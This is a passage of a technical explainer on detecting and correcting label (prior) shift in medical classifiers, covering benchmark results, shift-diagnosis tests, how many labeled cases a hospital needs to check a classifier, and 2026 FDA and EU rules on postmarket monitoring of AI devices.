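SENTRY did badly partly because of its settings. It was unstable on networks without pretraining, and the main runs used a batch size of 96 instead of the 16 in its original paper. One Office-Home task trains on product photographs and tests on ordinary ones. With a batch size of 16 on that task, SENTRY beat FixMatch by 78.1% to 71.4% when the priors stayed the same, but lost by 65.3% to 75.5% when they shifted (α = 0.5). SENTRY is therefore a reasonable choice for that task only if the developer expects stable priors.

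### Errors in the estimated priors

Garg and colleagues also measured how far the estimated priors were from the true ones, as the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. An estimate of 40% for a true prevalence of 30% scores 0.2, since the healthy share is also off by 10 points. They plotted these errors by type of data, and the pattern depends on which classifier supplied the predictions:

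- On images, the estimates were generally better with an adapted classifier, though possibly not at the severest level, where the paper's descriptions of its plots disagree.
- On tabular data, adapted classifiers gave better estimates only under severe prior shifts.
- On text, the unadapted classifier was slightly better.

RLSbench also compared RLLS and expectation-maximization (EM) with a simple average of the predicted probabilities. Neither approach was best at every severity of prior shift. The simple average presumably did better when the priors barely changed, as in the experiments with product reviews.

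The paper has no table of these errors by dataset, but the effect of reweighting on the unadapted classifier measures them indirectly, because reweighting with accurate prior estimates should usually raise accuracy.

| Data | Change in p(x\|y) | Effect of reweighting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | Later years | +2.6 |
| Comments | Different articles | +2.3 |
| MIMIC readmission | Later years | +1.4 |
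| Satellite images | Later years | +1.3 |
| Camelyon | Different hospitals | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fog, blur and similar | +0.8 |
| VisDA | Computer-generated to real | −1.3 |
| Office-Home | Product photographs to art and others | −1.5 |
| DomainNet | Photographs to sketches and others | −2.3 |

Reweighting lowered accuracy only on the three datasets where image style changed most. The number of classes does not explain this, because CIFAR-100 has more classes than VisDA or Office-Home and reweighting still raised its accuracy. The table only suggests that the style change caused the losses, since a badly calibrated classifier could lose accuracy even with the right priors. The results fit the bias formula and are mildly encouraging for hospitals, because reweighting did not lower accuracy on average when the change was a new hospital or a later year.

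### Priors that move independently of everything else

RLSbench changes the priors by sampling at random within each class of the target data, as a case-control study does, so the target class-conditionals are the same at every prevalence. In most of the medical cases described earlier, whatever changed the prevalence also changed the mix of patients within each class, as referral did at the French cervical smear clinic.

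This can make an estimator look better than it would be in practice. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% at a clinic where prevalence is 10%. As prevalence rises to 30%, the rates rise to 85% and 19%, changes about as large as those Murad and colleagues found between low-prevalence and high-prevalence studies. Using the old rates, the confusion-matrix estimator puts prevalence at 10% and then 41%, a rise of 31 points when the true rise was 20.

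A benchmark built like RLSbench would treat the drifted rates as the new site's rates and apply them at every prevalence. The estimates would be 22% at a prevalence of 10% and 41% at 30%. Both would be too high, but the 19-point rise between them would be close to the true rise of 20 points. The estimator would therefore appear able to track changes in prevalence at a new site, and the benchmark results would not show the exaggerated rise.

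Resampling by class also does not imitate a prevalence that changes because the inputs changed, as when a testing rule admits more people with fever. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* tested estimators under covariate shift. The simple average of predicted probabilities was the best of its reference methods there, while EM and two other estimators designed for label shift did worse. RLSbench's advice to reweight by RLLS may therefore not apply to such cases.

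The benchmark also scores classifiers by accuracy, which suits a ten-class photograph collection better than a cancer screening program. If six women in a thousand have cancer, a classifier that labels everyone cancer-free is 99.4% accurate. Garg and colleagues advise practitioners to take performance on any benchmark "with a grain of salt". They hope to add data from healthcare and self-driving, where priors and class-conditionals change together across places and over time.

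### Experiments since 2025

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, relaxed label shift in a more controlled way, by altering the test images themselves to set the size of the violation. In the milder version, they applied a slight blur and a brightness change of up to 10% with a probability of 30%. In the stronger version, they raised the probability to 50% and allowed heavier blur and brightness changes of up to 20%. They combined these alterations with changes in the class priors.

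The VRLS estimator is a version of EM's maximum-likelihood method that uses a classifier trained with a penalty on overconfident predictions. Over 100 trials per setting, its estimated importance weights had a lower mean squared error than those from the standard maximum-likelihood methods, under exact label shift and under both relaxed versions.

If 30% of the images in each class are altered at random, each class's distribution shifts by at most 0.30 in total variation distance, however severe the alteration. The effect on an estimate is usually much smaller. For example, if the classifier flags an extra 5% of the altered healthy images, the false-positive rate rises by only 1.5 points. But random blur is applied to every class alike, so it resembles a slightly worse camera rather than a change in disease severity or in who gets tested.

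Wu and colleagues chose artificial changes because, on visual inspection, the newly collected version of CIFAR-10 seemed to differ too much from the original for a small e. Garg and colleagues had also used newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs, but called that shift benign compared with the others in their image data. The definition does little to settle such disagreements when nobody can measure e. Wu and colleagues write that relaxed label shift still "lacks robust empirical validation in practical scenarios".

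Much recent work still assumes label shift. Zhang proposes an estimator that starts from the class shares among the most confident predictions, then adds the remaining cases in order of confidence and updates the priors after each one. It beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in tests that kept p(x|y) fixed. If a new scanner made the classifier confidently wrong, the estimator's starting point would be wrong too. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) tests combinations of text classifiers by raising the share of the class they find hardest until the test set contains nothing else. All the test cases come from a single pool, so this is also exact label shift.

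*Rethinking the Backbone in Class Imbalanced Federated Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) combines both changes, using Office-Home images of different styles and drawing the target class shares from a Dirichlet distribution. But its final evaluation set is balanced, so the experiment tests whether a method can learn from imbalanced target data, not whether it can estimate how common each class is. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine covariate and label shift. None of these experiments links the size of the prior change to the change within the classes, as a referral rule or an epidemic would.

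## Checking the assumption with a small labeled sample

RLSbench could measure every method's error because the benchmark includes target labels. A hospital usually has none, but it can get some by giving a random sample of its patients the reference test. It can then compare source and target patients within each class to check whether their features have the same distribution, as label shift assumes. Unlabeled data show only the mixture of the classes, so some violations can't be detected from them at any sample size.

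Labels can separate explanations that fit the same unlabeled data. Earlier, three explanations all produced a flagged rate of 41%. They differ in how many patients turn out to be ill:

| Explanation | Ill among all patients | Ill among flagged patients | Ill among unflagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift holds | 30% | 66% | 5% |
| Cases are milder | 42% | 72% | 21% |
| More healthy people resemble the ill | 10% | 22% | 2% |

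Labels for flagged patients would soon rule out the third explanation but would hardly help distinguish the first two, which differ mostly among the unflagged patients.

### DetectShift: testing each distribution separately

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, present a method called DetectShift. It uses labeled source and target data to test five hypotheses:

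| Hypothesis | What a rejection means |
|---|---|
| q(x, y) = p(x, y) | Something has changed |
| q(x) = p(x) | The inputs have changed |
| q(y) = p(y) | The class priors have changed |
| q(x\|y) = p(x\|y) | Label shift does not hold |
| q(y\|x) = p(y\|x) | Covariate shift does not hold |

Under label shift, the third hypothesis is false and the fourth is true. For each hypothesis, DetectShift estimates a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over target cases. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The total divergence splits in two ways:

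KL(x, y) = KL(y) + KL(x|y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x)

The sizes of the different shifts can therefore be compared. In the earlier example with three scores, prevalence rose from 10% to 40%, and the positives became milder in a way that the mixture test could not detect. The class priors contribute 0.311 of the total divergence of 0.350, and the change within the classes contributes 0.039. The inputs alone account for only 0.049. If the hospital knows the source shares exactly, a chi-squared test on about 40 confirmed positives would detect the change in severity 80% of the time at the 5% level. At a prevalence of 40%, finding that many positives takes about 100 random patients.

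For real data, DetectShift works as follows:

1. Pool the labeled source and target cases, and set some of them aside.
2. Train a classifier on the rest to predict from x and y which dataset a case came from. The odds it gives to "target", adjusted for the sizes of the datasets, estimate q(x, y)/p(x, y).
3. Average the log of this ratio over the target cases set aside, which gives KL(x, y). Do the same with x alone to get KL(x), and calculate KL(y) from the class shares.
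4. Subtract to get KL(x|y) and KL(y|x).
5. To test whether p(x|y) changed, shuffle the "source" and "target" tags among the set-aside cases of the same class and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If each class has the same feature distribution in both datasets, the tags within a class are interchangeable, so the test rejects at most 5% of the time at the 5% level. This holds for any sample size and any classifier in step 2, though a poor classifier makes real changes harder to detect. The label must be discrete. The test of p(y|x) has a weaker guarantee because it replaces the target labels with random draws from an estimate of p(y|x), and errors in that estimate can cause extra false alarms.

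### What the DetectShift experiments showed

Maia Polo and colleagues first simulated two classes with three normally distributed features. They changed the class priors and the class-conditional distributions separately, using 2,500 cases from each population for training and 2,500 for testing. Each test rejected about 5% of the time when the distribution it checked had not changed, and almost always when the change was large. With 500 cases, DetectShift was about as powerful as specialized tests for changes in p(x) or p(y), and clearly more powerful for changes in p(x|y) or p(y|x).

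They then created exact label shift in two image collections and a set of food reviews by putting different shares of each class in the source and target data. DetectShift detected changes in the priors, the inputs and p(y|x), except when the shift was small. It found no change in p(x|y), which is correct under label shift and shows that the test does not reject whenever class prevalence changes.

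The result was less clear for financial records of Brazilian consumers, which covered 20,000 people per month from August 2019 to May 2020. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within three months. Both p(x) and p(x|y) drifted increasingly from the start of the period, so label shift was a poor description even before the pandemic. From February 2020, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) accounted for more of the total change. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that bank relief measures, such as longer payment periods, caused this.

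They recommend the method for cases where target labels are scarce, but none of these experiments used only a few dozen. For small samples, they suggest training a classifier on x alone to tell target from source, using plentiful unlabeled target data, and replacing x with its output in step 2. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee but can discard evidence that the assumption fails. If the distribution of inputs is the same in both datasets but the class proportions for given inputs have changed, the classifier's output is the same for every input and the test detects nothing.

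A hospital that only wants to estimate prevalence can just check whether the classifier still flags the same share of ill patients and the same share of healthy patients.

### How many labels a check needs

Suppose the source sensitivity is 0.90 and the hospital wants to notice if it has fallen to 0.80. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual approximation for the number of confirmed positives is

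n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

At a prevalence of 10%, about 860 random patients contain 86 positives on average. To have a 90% chance of finding at least 86, the hospital should label about 980. Smaller changes and rarer diseases cost much more:

| Fall in sensitivity | Positives needed | Random cases at 10% prevalence | Random cases at 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
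| 0.90 to 0.80 | 86 | 860 | 14,300 |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 316 | 3,160 | 52,700 |

The formula assumes the source sensitivity is known exactly. If the developer instead estimated it from a sample with as many positives as the target sample, detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would take about 199 positives in each sample.

The same 860 patients include about 774 healthy ones, enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 20% to about 24%. At this prevalence, that rise would increase the confusion-matrix estimate by about 5 percentage points, while the fall in sensitivity would lower it by only 1.4. The fall in sensitivity still matters for patients, because the classifier would miss more of those who are sick.

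A random labeled sample also estimates prevalence without any assumption about shift. With 860 labels and a prevalence of 10%, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%. The check mainly helps the hospital decide whether it can keep using unlabeled data in later months.

### Why labeling only flagged cases is not enough

Hospitals often get labels only for flagged patients, because a flag leads to a biopsy or further test. From these labels alone, they cannot work out how many ill patients the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier flags 41% of patients and 66% of those turn out to be ill, so true positives make up 27% of all patients. Even with every flagged patient labeled, the hospital could not tell whether prevalence is 30% and sensitivity is 90%, or prevalence is 45% and sensitivity is 60%.

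The hospital therefore has to label some unflagged patients too, chosen at random, and weight the two groups by their sizes. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive, the classifier flags 2,600, and the hospital labels 300 from each group:

| | Patients | Labeled | Ill in the sample | Estimated ill in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,600 | 300 | 92 | 797 |
| Not flagged | 7,400 | 300 | 8 | 197 |

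The estimated sensitivity is 797 / (797 + 197) = 80%, and the estimated prevalence is 9.9%. Without the weights, the classifier would seem to have caught 92 of 100 ill patients, slightly more than the 90% in the source data.

Oversampling flagged patients finds more positives but does not make the sensitivity estimate more precise. Here the standard error is 5.7 points, compared with 5.2 for 600 patients chosen at random. The estimate depends mostly on the eight missed cases, so the hospital should use about 80% of its labels on unflagged patients, which lowers the standard error to 4.9 points.

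Splitting the unflagged patients by score helps more. Suppose 14% of all patients score just below the threshold and 10% of them are ill, while 60% score low and 1% of them are ill. If the hospital labels the near-threshold group at a higher rate, about 600 labels give the same precision as 860 random ones. But it must still sample the low scorers, since a new variant or a new kind of case might produce low scores.

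### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Some labels take months to arrive, and they may arrive sooner for severe disease. In an earlier example, 30% of ill patients had severe disease, and the classifier caught 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, for an overall sensitivity of 70.5%. If 90% of the severe cases but only 30% of the mild ones have been diagnosed after one month, the sensitivity among diagnosed patients is 80%. Ill patients who have not yet been diagnosed are also counted as healthy, which distorts the false-positive rate. The remedy is to use the same fixed follow-up period as in the source data and leave out patients who have not completed it.

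Missing labels can distort the check as much as late ones. Suppose the hospital samples 860 patients and finds 86 ill, of whom the classifier flagged 69. Another 40 unflagged patients in the sample never return for the reference test, so the hospital cannot label them. If all 40 are healthy, the classifier caught 69 of 86 ill patients (80%). If all 40 are ill, it caught 69 of 126 (55%). Reporting both figures is more honest than dropping the 40, particularly if they stayed away because they felt well.

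Staff can also record inputs differently depending on the label. In the Israeli COVID-19 records, staff recorded symptoms more fully for people who tested positive. If a hospital compared those records with symptoms collected before testing, a class-wise test would reject label shift even if the disease and the people tested had not changed. The reference test should also be the same in both datasets, since an imperfect one can make sensitivity appear to change when only prevalence has.

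### Labels needed for reliable lists of diagnoses

Han and colleagues, who proved the earlier result about needlessly long lists of plausible classes, also give a procedure that uses target labels to shorten the lists. For every class, the shortened lists should still include the true class at least 90% of the time.

For each class, the procedure sorts the classifier's scores on labeled target cases and sets a cutoff from one of the highest scores, so that with high confidence the cutoff covers 90% of the class. If there are too few cases to support such a cutoff, the class goes on every list. For K classes and 95% confidence overall, the smallest usable number per class is

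ln(0.05 / 2K) / ln(0.9), rounded up

This gives 42 labels per class for two classes, 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345 classes. With so few labels, the cutoffs are cautious and the lists are long. The number of labels per class needed to bring every cutoff within ε of the ideal one grows in proportion to log(K)/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no procedure with label counts fixed in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case.

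When labels come from a random stream of patients, rare classes determine how large the sample must be. At a prevalence of 10%, finding 42 positives takes about 420 patients on average. In a simulation with 345 classes, some of them ten times as common as others, labeling an average of 91 cases per class still left 59% of the classes without a usable cutoff.

On real shifts, a very small labeled target sample can work worse than source labels. Han and colleagues tested this on recordings of 60 human actions by people absent from the source data. They compared cutoffs from source labels with ordinary cutoffs from target labels, which lack the confidence guarantee. In the weakest tenth of classes, lists from the source cutoffs included the true class 79% of the time, compared with 76% for lists from 19 target labels per class. The target cutoffs did better only at about 42 labels per class.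 With 79 labels per class, cutoffs with the guarantee produced lists 4.4 times as long as the ordinary cutoffs did.

The guarantee assumes that the labeled cases are drawn independently from each target class, but it assumes nothing about how source and target data are related. The accuracy rate also requires scores near the cutoff to be reasonably common. The procedure does not test the label-shift assumption, so it does not directly show a hospital whether its prevalence estimates are right. The result also does not show that label-free methods fail under label shift. In a simulation of pure label shift, results with source cutoffs stayed close to the intended 90%. The lower limit does not apply to procedures that choose which cases to label as they go, and these might need fewer labels.

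### Confirming a correction as labels arrive

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* starts from a correction that someone has already chosen. A hospital might believe from a survey that prevalence has risen from 10% to 30%, and adjust the classifier's predicted risks accordingly. The test checks whether incoming labels support the adjustment. It starts with a total of 1 and, for each labeled patient, multiplies the total by

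corrected probability of the observed label / uncorrected probability of the observed label

The hospital accepts the correction if the total exceeds 20. If the uncorrected probabilities are right, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so the hospital can check after every label and stop at any time.

With the usual classifier, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the correction raises a flagged patient's risk from 33% to 66% and an unflagged patient's from 1.4% to 5.1%. The total therefore changes by these factors:

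| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| Not flagged | 3.71 | 0.96 |

If label shift holds and prevalence is 30%, the total passes 20 after about 28 labels on average. But if the cases are milder and prevalence is 42%, it passes 20 after about 11, because more patients are ill than the uncorrected classifier predicts. The hospital would then accept the label-shift correction sooner, although label shift is false and the proposed prevalence is 12 points too low. If prevalence has stayed at 10% and more healthy people resemble the ill, the total shrinks, so the hospital would rarely accept the correction.

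The test compares two sets of predictions to determine whether the corrected ones are better. The correction relies on the label-shift assumption, which the test does not check. The test also does not establish that the correction is the right size, a limitation noted in the paper. The hospital must choose the correction before seeing any of the labels used in the test.

The 5% limit depends on the uncorrected probabilities being accurate. In simulations with a numerical outcome instead of classes, false alarms occurred in 3.25% of runs of 200 labels when the source model was accurate. The rate rose to 36% when the model's variance was half the true value, and to 91% when it was a quarter. With 50 labels, the test detected a real shift 96% of the time, compared with 99% for a test that fixes the sample size in advance. The paper reports no experiments on real data.

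The hospital can use patients' inputs to choose whom to label, for example by labeling only flagged patients, without raising the false-alarm rate. But the order in which cases are added to the total can't depend on their labels. If positive results come back before negative ones and are added first, five flagged positives in a row are enough to push the total past 20 without any shift.

### What regulators ask for in 2026

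The main US document on monitoring AI medical devices is a draft guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025. The agency listed finalizing it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), so it was still a draft at the start of October 2026. Its central recommendation is that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*).

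The draft also recommends that manufacturers report measures such as sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and break performance down by disease severity, site and data collection equipment. Calculating these measures requires labeled cases, but the FDA asks for the figures in the description of the device's validation study. When safe use depends on users monitoring the device themselves, the manufacturer should describe the tools and methods for this. These recommendations are nonbinding, so the draft does not require anyone to label a sample of patients after the device is on sale.

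In autumn 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers and others how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, a choice similar to that between labeled and unlabeled checks. The agency described this as a request for discussion, not a change in policy, according to 24x7, a magazine for healthcare technology managers. Industry groups replied that existing quality-system controls are enough, as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports.

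The FDA (2026) raised monitoring again in an August discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if it relies more on monitoring afterwards. That would be risky if the monitoring tracked only the flagged rate or checked only flagged patients. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no current expectations for manufacturers.

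In the European Union, AI medical devices fall under both the medical-device regulations and the AI Act. The medical-device regulations already require manufacturers to gather performance data after sale, but do not specify how many cases to label. The AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements for medical technologies until August 2028, and Digital Policy Alert records that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to a Council of the EU document, the original proposal included dropping the standard monitoring plan that the AI Act would have prescribed. Without a standard plan, manufacturers would have more say over whether their monitoring includes labeled cases.
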